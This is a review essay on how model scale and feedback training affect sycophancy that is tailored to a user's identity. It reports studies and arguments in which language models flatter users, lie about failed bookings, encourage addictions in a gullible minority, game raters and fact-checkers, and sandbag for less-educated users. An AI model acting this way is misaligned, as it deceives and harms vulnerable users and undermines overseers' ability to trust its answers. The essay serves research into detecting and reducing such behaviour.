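# How scale and feedback training affect sycophancy tailored to the user

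## What tailoring to a user means and how it is measured

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to favor the user's views or self-image over accuracy or sound judgment. Chatbots praise weak essays, drop correct answers when a user objects, and take the user's side in disputes after hearing only the user's account. Few researchers doubt that this happens, but they disagree about how much it depends on who the user seems to be, and about whether larger models, or models with more training on human feedback, tailor their answers more closely.

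Suppose Anna and Ben ask an assistant the same contested question, in the same words: should a state raise its minimum wage? Before asking, Anna mentions that she volunteers for progressive candidates, and Ben mentions that he chairs a conservative club. Neither has given an opinion on wages.

An assistant that tends to agree indiscriminately treats Anna and Ben alike. It compliments both on a thoughtful question and endorses any opinion either one offers. Echoing is the narrower habit of repeating an opinion the user has stated, which requires no guess about who the user is. If Anna writes that the wage should go up, the assistant says that it should, and it would have told Ben the same if he had typed her sentence.

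Tailoring means that the answer changes with the user's stated or inferred identity, politics or expertise while the question stays the same. For example, Anna, who has given no opinion, gets the case for a raise, while Ben, who mentions a conservative club, gets the case against it. To tailor its answer to Ben, the model has to infer from the club that he is probably opposed. A user model is the information a model holds or infers about a user that can influence its answers. Researchers sometimes look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute such as political leaning from the model's internal activations.

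The evaluator is the person or program whose judgment sets the model's reward or score. Evaluator modeling means inferring what the evaluator will check and reward, and answering accordingly. If a grader who likes balance and cited evidence scores both conversations, a model that does this would give Anna and Ben the same even-handed summary, which might please neither of them. But if Anna herself presses the thumbs-up button, she is both user and evaluator, so the answer tailored to her is also the one that suits the evaluator. In that case, an experimenter who varies only the user cannot tell tailoring from evaluator modeling.

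### Where the evaluator comes in

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning (or supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learns from sample requests paired with good answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a common next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A preference model learns from these comparisons to score new responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Some developers use an AI system for some of the comparisons, and some preference optimization methods skip the separate preference model. When developers publish their models at several of these stages,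 outsiders can run the same test on each one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 versions from five model families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*.

The people who judge responses are sometimes the users who made the request and sometimes not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares several collections of these judgments. In one, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena, a public website, has real users vote on pairs of answers. In either case, judges who like hearing their own views repeated would favor responses that agree with them, which is why many researchers suspect that this stage of training contributes to sycophancy.

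The gap between user and evaluator also makes tailoring important to AI safety. According to the continuity argument, sycophancy and strategic deception are stages of one progression, driven by growing skill at modeling the evaluator. A model that fits its answer to Anna's politics already uses a guess about a person to win approval. A more capable model could use the same skill to work out what its grader checks, and behave well only there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the later part of such a progression, in which flawed rewards and a model's knowledge of its own situation lead it to exploit the reward deliberately, and deceptive alignment could make misaligned goals hard to remove by training. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* connects sycophancy and deception differently, interpreting some apparent scheming in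 models with evaluation awareness (the recognition that a test is under way) as sycophancy toward the researchers. Whether current models tailor their answers at all, or only echo the user, bears on whether the first stage of the progression exists.

### The four-condition test

Real users who disclose their politics tend to disclose opinions as well, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in ordinary conversations. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates them with four conditions: the model sees the question alone, with the user's identity, with an opinion from a user of unknown identity, or with both identity and opinion.

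Write S(i, o) for the stance of the answer when the prompt carries identity i and opinion o, with a dash where one is missing. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), the two quantities of interest are:

- identity effect = S(conservative, –) − S(progressive, –)
- opinion effect = S(–, right-leaning) − S(–, left-leaning)

Each measure is the change in the answer when the experimenter swaps one thing and holds the rest fixed. Fu and colleagues report shifts from a baseline, which is the answer to the question alone. Subtracting the leftward shift from the rightward one cancels the baseline, so the difference is the same quantity.

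The scores below are invented. They describe two imaginary assistants that answer the minimum-wage question.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| Progressive user | −1 | −4 |
| Conservative user | −1 | +3 |
| Opinion for the raise | −5 | −2 |
| Opinion against the raise | +3 | 0 |
| Progressive user, for the raise | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative user, against the raise | +3 | +3 |
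| Progressive user, against the raise | +3 | −3 |
| Conservative user, for the raise | −5 | +1 |

Assistant A has an identity effect of −1 − (−1) = 0 and an opinion effect of 3 − (−5) = 8. It echoes. Assistant B has an identity effect of 3 − (−4) = 7 and an opinion effect of 0 − (−2) = 2, so it mostly tailors. Now suppose that a researcher had tested only typical users, the progressive who favors the raise and the conservative who opposes it. Both assistants would have swung by exactly 8 points, and the researcher could not have told them apart. The untypical users give the difference away. A conservative who favors the raise gets −5 from Assistant A, which follows the opinion, and +1 from Assistant B, which mostly follows the label. (Indiscriminate agreement with every stated opinion would look like Assistant A on this scale, and mere praise would not register at all.)

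The experiment used 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short neutral news passage, and nine user types from the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. Thirteen models wrote comments of up to 200 words, and a panel of three models, two of which were among the thirteen, scored them. The user's identity alone shifted the comments of all thirteen models. More surprisingly, models with larger identity effects tended to have smaller opinion effects (rank correlation −0.76). Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had an identity effect of 4.6 and an opinion effect of 10.3. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an identity effect of 15.8 but moved 5.2 points against the stated opinion, so it would have seemed fairly robust in a test that supplied only opinions.

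I would not read those identity effects as pure inference, though the design is the best available for the purpose.

The identity text was a paragraph about the voter type and could include party alignment, in which case the model only had to infer a policy stance from a party. The instructions also described the analysis as being "for a user whose background is provided below", which comes close to asking for an adjusted answer. Fu and colleagues call the step from label to presumed stance a "stereotype", using the word descriptively, without implying malice. They placed identity in the system prompt and opinion in the user's message, but both effects persisted when they switched the placement for two of the models. The scoring is less precise, as the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 on 100 responses to prompts with both signals.

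Other experiments include controls that this one lacks. Yao and colleagues add a sentence that names an answer option without endorsing it, because mentioning an option can by itself change a model's answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give some models the wrong user's profile, to check whether any profile would have the same effect.

Many studies measure only one of the two effects. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and told them in some prompts that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments became more positive or negative to match. Sharma and colleagues call this tailoring, but they measured an opinion effect, because the user had stated the preference. Another common measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to the wrong answer a user or source endorses. It depends on both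 how strongly the suggestion influences the model and how much the model preferred its own answer beforehand.

### When fitting the answer to the user is right

A large identity effect isn't necessarily a fault. If Anna asks which retirement account suits her, the answer should take her age and income into account, and a nurse and a worried parent who ask about the same drug can reasonably get explanations of different depth. The minimum-wage question is different because the policy's effects don't depend on who is asking. If an assistant gives its own verdict, and that verdict reverses with the asker's politics, at least one of the two verdicts is not its best judgment. Milder cases are harder to classify. An assistant might choose examples that a conservative reader cares about and still reach the same conclusion it would for anyone else, yet this could show up as a small shift to the right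 on a single stance score.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning that the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. Their grader, itself a language model, first labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the response if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Agreeing with a valid claim is not flagged, and attacking one counts as a separate error, inappropriate pushback. The grader matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 responses. This is some evidence that the grader is consistent, but weaker evidence that people outside the team would label the responses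 the same way.

The distinction matters in practice for assistants that keep a memory profile, a stored summary of the user that the assistant receives with each new question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, separates three failures: accepting the user's false statements, confirming memories that are not in the store, and siding with the user in moral or social dilemmas regardless of the circumstances. Recalling a user's peanut allergy when they ask for a recipe is none of these. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while the wrong user's profile had little effect. This suggests tailoring, but part of the rise may come from added credibility, because they wrote each message for the matching persona and the profile therefore also supports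 what the message claims.

### One word, many behaviors

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers to find what researchers have measured as sycophancy. It classifies responses by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and whether they do so explicitly or implicitly. Positions are divided into verifiable and subjective ones, and personal responses into those about traits and those about emotions, which makes eight categories. Most of the papers (44) study explicit capitulation on verifiable claims. Only one covers implicit deference to a user's supposed ability or status, such as lower standards in feedback.

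Results do not carry over well from one type of sycophancy test to another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, where answers are challenged with factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers validation and framing in personal advice.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct position after pushback scored highest, at 2.13, and unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Giving simpler responses to users who appear less educated was rated slightly non-sycophantic, at −0.56. This is the only item in which the answer depends on the user's apparent background, and it concerns only complexity, so the rating doesn't show how the experts would judge a less accurate answer for the same user. Averaged over the whole panel, the ratings were very reliable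 (0.96), but reliability for a single rater was only 0.18, so one expert's ratings are a poor guide to what the field considers sycophantic. The experts agreed more on broad statements: 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, and 89% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is its primary cause. The 89% figure measures what respondents believe about training, and 47 of them had written papers in the review.

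This scheme has no separate category for tailoring because it sorts responses by their subject and openness, not by whether another user would have received a different response. Ye and colleagues list policy advice that follows a user's politics or identity under explicit behavior, but they assign tests based on identity cues to implicit behavior. Their list of test methods is more useful here. Belief injection, in which the user states a view along with the question, measures an opinion effect. Identity cues without a stated view measure an identity effect. Rebuttal tests challenge an answer the model has already given, usually without information about who is objecting, so a rise in flip rates with model size would not by itself be evidence of tailoring.

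## The view that capability and feedback training produce tailoring

Some AI safety researchers expect tailoring to increase as models improve. They argue that training on human approval rewards a model for predicting what particular people approve of, and that more capable models can do this better. For example, a weak model can only repeat a user's opinion of the minimum wage after she gives it, while a strong model could work out what she wants to hear beforehand.

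### Learning to please the rater

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can only judge candidates by how they behave in a trial. Candidates may be Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. Any of them could pass the trial. Training on human ratings has the same weakness, because it strengthens whatever behavior raters approve of, regardless of what produces it. A financial-advice model that gets approval when its customers make a lot of money could learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, since the returns look excellent.

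Cotra uses "Sycophant" for a model that pursues approval by any means, including faking evidence, so her term covers much more than agreeing with a user. If raters discover a trick and mark it down, the model might become honest or learn to hide its tricks, and she doubts developers could tell which had happened.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra gave more weight to what the model knows about its raters. She imagines a developer using human feedback to train a model called Alex on varied tasks until it can do scientific research unaided. Alex would be like an English major who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades. When raters are wrong about a fact and Alex knows better, Alex earns less reward for telling the truth than for saying what the raters believe. Training therefore pushes Alex toward what Cotra calls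 playing the training game, which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible to its raters, even when that requires disregarding their intent. Her milder examples include white lies and "bending its answers to suit their political ideology".

She thinks better raters wouldn't remove this incentive. If the developer hires more thoughtful people, Alex gains by finding the mistakes they make. If the developer sets traps, Alex gains by estimating how likely a given situation is to be a trap. Honesty would score as well as the training game only if training included no situation where Alex could tell that a lie would be rewarded.

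In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and career-advice organization, Cotra contrasted this with an older worry that AI systems would fail to understand what people want. She is concerned because she expects them to have "a really good psychological model of humans". She said that once developers give a thumbs up to some behavior and a thumbs down to other behavior, models acquire a fairly human-like sense of which behavior gets which rating.

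These essays are arguments about future systems. Alex is far more capable than any model of 2022, and Cotra described GPT-3's knowledge of its own situation as superficial and inconsistent. She also assumes a developer who takes only basic safety measures. She doesn't consider political flattery dangerous in itself, but it matters to her because a strategy that produces small deceptions in the laboratory might produce large ones after deployment. Her 2021 essay also reports the optimists' reply that the easiest model for training to find may be one that answers questions honestly, and that models may act largely out of habit without pursuing approval or any other long-term goal.

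In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) applies the view to existing models. He writes that "More capable models can better recognize the specific circumstances under which they are trained", which makes them more likely to behave as expected in those circumstances and differently elsewhere. His two examples come from tests that Perez and colleagues ran on models of several sizes in 2022. One is sycophancy, or flattering a user's stated beliefs. The other is sandbagging, in which a model endorses common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated.

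The examples don't support his claim equally well. A model can flatter a stated belief without recognizing anything about its training, since the belief is in the prompt. Sandbagging does require an inference about the user, but even there the model might be continuing a pattern from ordinary text, in which people of different backgrounds get different answers. Bowman acknowledges an opposing trend, in which more capable models are better at learning the behavior developers intend and many control techniques work better on larger models, at least for simple tasks.

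Jacob Steinhardt's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) gives a reason to expect a shift from echoing to tailoring. It proposes that a capability will probably emerge if it would help a model reduce its training loss, the error measure that training minimizes, and that with scale "simpler heuristics will tend to get replaced by more complex heuristics". Repeating the user's opinion is a simple heuristic, while inferring an opinion from a club membership is a more complex one that also works when the user hasn't stated an opinion. Both proposals are rules of thumb, and the second doesn't specify how large a model must be before the more complex heuristic takes over.

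Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' misbehavior to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, particularly in how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. It discusses models that try to appear successful, so it supports the general claim about graders but doesn't directly address tailoring to users.

### When tailoring earns more reward

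Feedback training gives a model an incentive to tailor its answers only if the model can guess raters' views accurately enough. Suppose that 60% of raters are of type L and 40% are of type R, and that each rater writes a question and grades the answer 1 if it matches their view and 0 otherwise. A model that gives everyone the L answer scores 0.6 on average. A model that guesses each rater's type and tailors its answer to that guess scores p, the share of raters it guesses correctly. Tailoring therefore scores higher only when p exceeds 0.6, so a model that guesses correctly 55% of the time would do better to give everyone the L answer.

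However, the model doesn't need to guess every rater's type to do well. It can give the L answer by default and switch only when there is a clear sign that the rater is type R. If 2% of raters are type R and mention a conservative club, and no type L rater ever does, switching for those raters raises both p and the average reward from 0.6 to 0.62. The gain is small, but it requires no general skill at reading people.

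When raters state their opinion in the question, p equals 1 even for a weak model, because the answer that earns the reward is already in the prompt, so echoing that opinion doesn't prove that the model is modeling the user. Say that 90% of raters state their view and the model guesses the others' views with 80% accuracy. Compared with a fixed answer that matches 60% of raters, echoing adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the average reward, and guessing adds only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Training on conversations like these would teach the model to echo stated views long before it taught the model to infer unstated ones.

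Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's answers depart from those of the starting model, which may be the base model or an instruction-tuned version. If tailoring incurs an average penalty of c, it raises the net reward only when p exceeds 0.6 + c. The penalty applies only where the answer changes, so it does little to discourage targeting a small group. It may also be close to zero if the starting model already answers different people differently.

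Some raters check facts and reward only the correct answer. Suppose they make up a share f of each type, and the L view is correct on a factual question. The fixed L answer then earns 0.6 + 0.4f. A tailoring model loses reward whenever it gives a checker the R answer, so it earns more than the fixed answer only when its guessing accuracy p exceeds 0.6/(1 − 0.8f). That threshold is about 71% if a fifth of raters check, and if half check, even perfect guesses earn only as much as the fixed answer.

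| Situation | Fixed L answer earns | Tailored answer earns | Tailoring pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward their own view | 0.6 | p | p > 0.6 |
| Raters state that view first | 0.6 | 1 | always, by echoing |
| Departures incur an average penalty c | 0.6 | p − c | p > 0.6 + c |
| A share f check facts, and L is correct | 0.6 + 0.4f | 0.4f + p(1 − 0.8f) | p > 0.6/(1 − 0.8f) |

Fact-checkers reduce a model's incentive to guess people's politics but create an incentive to guess who the fact-checkers are. A model that could identify them would give them the correct answer and tell everyone else what they already believe. This is a small-scale example of Cotra's point about better raters.

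This calculation assumes that the rater is also the user. Suppose a stranger from the same 60/40 population grades the answer. Even if the model knows the user's view perfectly and tailors its answer to it, the answer matches the grader's view only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the fixed answer. Unless graders put themselves in the user's place, feedback from strangers should train the model not to tailor its answers.

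*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes more formally how biased preferences change behavior. It shows that the direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the model before feedback training, between endorsing the belief in the prompt and the learned reward. If answers that endorse the user's belief already tend to score higher than the model's other answers, training makes endorsement more common. The result covers both stated and implied beliefs, so it applies to tailoring as much as to echoing. Which of the two grows depends on which answers earn higher reward and what the starting model already does.

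### Training that singles out exploitable users

Companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free and have commercial reasons to raise user satisfaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated feedback of this kind. Their experiment is the clearest demonstration that training can teach a model to single out particular users, but it is dated because the models are far weaker than the assistants of 2026. The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with checks on Google's Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

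The team built four environments, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for them. In the therapy environment, users describe an urge such as drinking, gambling or theft, and reward the assistant for supporting it. In the booking environment, the assistant's booking tool fails and the user can't see that it failed. In the advice environment, users wonder whether to try something harmful, and rate the rest of the conversation more highly if they try it. In the political environment, users ask questions that reveal their opinions, and they like strong agreement.

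In each round of training, the current model held conversations with simulated users. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took the user's perspective and rated the responses from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples without needing paired comparisons, then updated the model for the next round.

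When every user rewarded harmful answers, harmful behavior appeared in all four environments within a few rounds, although Llama was safety-trained and mostly well behaved at the start. It encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and left out the risks of harmful choices. In the political environment, it came to agree with even extreme views. This is poor evidence of tailoring, because users largely revealed their opinions, and repeating them would be enough to earn the reward. In one sample prompt, the user worries that classroom screens are crowding out basic skills and asks whether the assistant agrees.

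The therapy environment provides the better test. Williams and colleagues divided its users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement of the harmful urge, and others who rewarded sound advice. The model saw notes about each user, including character traits, which implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot in gameable users and independence in the rest. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still advising everyone else properly. It would have received less reward if it had encouraged the harmful urge in every user or given every user sound advice.

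The model clearly tailored its advice, but follow-up runs, in which half of the users were gameable, suggest that it didn't need to learn anything about gullibility to do so. In one version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model picked up the harmful behavior faster than it had with the gullible traits. The team suspects that the word "gullible" had made the model behave more cautiously. A model can exploit any cue that predicts feedback without learning why these users are easy to please.

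Other runs removed the notes. When the users' messages differed only faintly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one exchange but did so easily in two. When both groups opened with identical messages and differed only later in the conversation, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, as did 20% of those with other users. The model could therefore identify gameable users from conversation alone, though with many mistakes. These runs split the users evenly, so they don't show that it could find a 2% minority this way.

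### Mitigations and missed warnings

Two attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. The first added standard safety data to the training, which reduced the harm only slightly, even when that data made up 75% of the total. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the model could learn from them. Screening often helped, but none of the four versions tried worked reliably, including one with a stricter five-point scale and one that turned vetoed conversations into negative examples. In the booking environment, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all. In the therapy and political environments, it still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the screener had let through.

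Standard sycophancy tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests from Sharma and colleagues, the feedback test and one in which the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. Scores often didn't change after the harmful training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The fairly clear reason is that these tests vary an opinion but include nothing that would mark the user as gullible or dependent. Adding safety data even improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully in the therapy environment.

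The team also asked a model to write out its reasoning before it answered two copies of the same user, one with gameable traits and one without. The reasoning for the gameable copy almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes referred to the user's dependence on the chatbot. This may not show intent, because the team had instructed the model to keep questioning its own motives, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces an answer.

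### How far simulated users limit the result

Real feedback is sparser and less regular than a language model's ratings. When a simulator follows written instructions, gullibility or a taste for red predicts reward almost perfectly. Real users give feedback for all kinds of reasons, so any single cue predicts reward less well. The main model also trained on ratings from a copy of itself, and it may have exploited quirks that the two shared. But the Gemma-2 models learned harmful behavior too, so shared quirks can't be the whole explanation.

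Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation need only be realistic for a small minority of users, because 2% was enough to produce tailoring. This answers doubts about how many exploitable users exist, but it doesn't settle whether those users leave cues that predict their feedback well enough for training to find them. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will grade it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The main exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves.

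Companies do train on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built from "Love" reactions to Meta's AI chatbot. The model receives the latest message, the response, and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and predicts whether the user will react with "Love". A reward model with that much context could in principle learn that different users love different answers. Meta combines it with two other reward models. One rewards helpfulness, based on the preferences of expert annotators, and the other penalizes harmful responses. These two models serve roughly the same purpose as the fact-checkers in the calculation above.

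*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers models that a company trains for engaging conversation, reports that predictions of whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs up were unsuitable as direct training targets. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with an ordinary preference model. But users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. The rate of positive feedback also varied with the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so reward models could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the response. The developers now use these signals only as one input when they rank candidate responses.

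This is good evidence that real feedback is exploitable. But the problems it describes are closer to indiscriminate flattery and shortcuts based on the type of request, and none involves a model that learned which users were vulnerable.

Recent models can target vulnerable people when given a goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as assistants for a business that wanted to influence its customers. Fourteen models pushed the business's goal, and 12 targeted customers who had disclosed distress or financial strain, with different tactics for each. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting, which suggests that developers can prevent it. Because the business gave the models the goal and the customers disclosed their vulnerability, the study shows that current models are capable of this targeting, but not that feedback training leads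 them to do it. The study also helps explain why the vetoes in the 2024 experiment did so little. Language models without special training told exploitative pushes from other pushes with at most 62% accuracy, compared with 79% for detectors trained on the task.

The later work makes the 2024 finding that user feedback rewards bad behavior more credible outside the simulation. The other 2024 finding, that training on this feedback teaches a model to treat a vulnerable minority differently, still depends on simulated users.

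### Flattery that looks like criticism

If models become better at pleasing particular people, some of the flattery should become harder to notice. In *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026), the blogger Sean Goedecke suspects this is already happening to "smart, neurotic information workers", who dislike open praise. He suggests that the best way to flatter them is to disagree without making them feel stupid. The model raises an objection that the user can answer by clarifying the idea, and the user comes away feeling like someone who welcomes rigorous criticism.

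Goedecke's evidence is anecdotal. When he asks for comments on a draft that argues from A to B to C, the model sometimes recommends starting with B. He makes the change and gives the new version to a fresh instance of the same model, which sometimes recommends starting with A. He takes this as superficial pushback for his benefit. A simpler explanation is that a model asked for suggestions will produce some, and has no stable preference between the two orders. If so, the same thing would happen to any user, whatever the model inferred about them.

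An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a draft and submit it under several descriptions of the writer, from a nervous beginner to a confident expert who says praise is annoying. If Goedecke is right, the expert would get more objections than the beginner but would hear about the serious flaw less often than a user who gave no description. He is right that current benchmarks focus on the obvious kinds of sycophancy, and a test that counts disagreement as resistance would score this behavior as an improvement. His explanation remains a conjecture, and he says he doesn't know whether frontier models are less sycophantic overall.

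### What the view predicts

Size should matter most when the cues are subtle. Any model can copy a stated opinion, and even a small one can probably connect a party label with a position on the minimum wage, so neither test can show much about how skill grows with size. A more informative test would give models of different sizes, all trained the same way, only indirect hints about the user and check whether the identity effect grows with size. If larger models infer users' politics more accurately but their answers shift no more than those of smaller models, greater capability alone isn't producing tailoring.

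At a given model size, feedback training should increase the identity effect, and more training should increase it further. According to the calculation, the increase also depends on who grades the conversations, which discussions of RLHF often leave out. It should be largest when users grade their own conversations, and should shrink or reverse when strangers grade without taking the user's side. If the identity effect is just as large before feedback training, that would point to pretraining or instruction tuning as the cause instead.

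The view also implies that models will respond to whichever user cues predicted reward in training, however arbitrary, and will ignore equally prominent cues that didn't. If a model targets exploitable users, tests should reveal this only when they include the cues it responds to, so a good average score on a general sycophancy benchmark is weak evidence that the model doesn't target them.

The sharpest prediction is that a model that has learned to seek approval from whoever sets the reward should tailor its answer to the evaluator, even when the evaluator isn't the user. If Anna asks about the minimum wage and the prompt adds that a panel of conservative economists will grade the answer, the model should fit its answer to the panel instead of Anna. If the answer still follows Anna's politics, the model has learned to respond to users, and the claim that it is playing Cotra's training game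 needs separate evidence.

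## The view that models follow cues and resist pressure better as they grow

Some researchers explain tailoring without appealing to approval. They argue that a model trained to predict text will fit its reply to the kind of person who is writing, because replies in the training text do the same. They also argue that more capable models change fewer of their answers when a user suggests a different one. Either claim could be true without the other.

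### Tailoring as text prediction

Perez and colleagues suggested the first explanation in 2022, when they found that their models sided with users even before any feedback training. Internet text contains conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit. Suppose that 70% of replies to posts about the minimum wage come from the poster's own side and the rest from the other, and that all progressives support a raise while all conservatives oppose it. A model trained only to predict text should then argue for the raise 70% of the time after Anna's message and 30% of the time after Ben's, which is a large identity effect without any feedback training.

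In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) makes the general argument that a model can better predict the rest of a document if it infers what sort of person wrote the beginning. He claims that language models sometimes do infer an author's beliefs and goals, and that the inference then shapes what they write.

Andreas's simplest demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten statements that its author believes, and the articles have no author labels. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles. A linear probe on the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type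 A statements 89% of the time.

Andreas finds something similar in larger models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered about 38% truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts contained the relevant facts. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were wrong more often than small ones, so models that predict text better can also copy popular mistakes more faithfully. Andreas stresses that such results show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and the models he discusses are several generations old.

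This argument does not fully explain tailoring, because Andreas writes about authors and a chat has two. A model that infers Ben is conservative can predict what Ben would write next. To produce a conservative reply, it must also predict that the person answering Ben is conservative, which is true on some websites and false on others. On a debate forum, most replies to Ben's post would come from progressives.

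*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a way to fill the gap. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would reply that way to that message. If the examples show the Assistant siding with users, the model should come to play an agreeable character in other conversations too. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found features inside a model that are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic. Strengthening those features made the assistant sycophantic too. The assistant's flattery can therefore draw on what the model learned about human flatterers, although the experiment doesn't show why an assistant flatters when nobody is adjusting its features.

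### Holding a user model and using it to please

The encyclopedia network encoded a guess about the author and used it, although approval played no part. For a chatbot, three claims need separate evidence: that the model encodes information about the user, that this information changes its answer, and that the answer changes in a particular direction because approval rewarded that change. Probe studies address only the first claim, and the four-condition test addresses only the second.

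Three assistants might all infer Ben's politics from his club but choose their answers in different ways. The first ignores the inference and gives him the answer it would give Anna. The second writes whatever usually follows a conservative's message. The third writes whatever Ben would rate highly. The second and third would probably give the same answer on the minimum wage, so we can't distinguish them by finding an identity effect.

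They diverge when the usual reply differs from the reply that earns a reward. Williams and colleagues created such a case with simulated users. In one version, the exploitable users were those who liked red. Ordinary text doesn't connect liking red with wanting encouragement to drink, so the model must have learned the connection from feedback.

Even there, Cotra's training game would require more than a learned response to a cue. The model would have to work out what raters reward in situations new to it.

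### Why a firmly held answer survives

The claim about pressure depends on two quantities. A model's margin is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one before anyone has suggested anything. In log-odds, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces the margin:

margin after the suggestion = margin before − push

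The model changes its answer when the push from the user's suggestion is greater than the model's margin in favor of its original answer. In the invented cases below, the user suggests the wrong answer to a two-option question.

| Model | Margin | Push | Margin afterwards | Probability of its own answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% → 38% | flips |
| Large, moved further | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98% → 73% | holds |
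| Large, moved equally far | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 98% → 92% | holds |
| Large, moved less | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 98% → 97% | holds |

In the second row, the large model's confidence moved twice as far as the small model's, but the large model kept its answer. It ended as confident as the small model had been at the start. A researcher who records only flips would see the same result in all three of the large model's rows. So even if larger models flip less often, a user's words could influence them more than they influence smaller models, by the same amount, or less.

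"Twice as far" also depends on the unit. Suppose training merely sharpens a model's probabilities, tripling every log-odds value. The small model's margin becomes 3 and its push 4.5, so the answer still flips. Resistance improves only if margins grow faster than pushes. In the second row, the large model moved by three quarters of its margin and the small one by one and a half times its margin, so by that standard the large model was swayed less. For this reason, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), which measures margin and push in 56 open models, reports the push both in log-odds and relative to the spread of each model's margins.

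Yao and colleagues calculated both the margin and the push from the probabilities that a model assigns to the lettered options, with and without the suggestion. They sorted the questions each model answered correctly into fifths by margin. Between the fifth with the smallest margins and the fifth with the largest, the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by a factor of three at most, while margins grew several-fold and flips became much rarer. A model's overall flip rate therefore mostly reflects its margins, as this view predicts.

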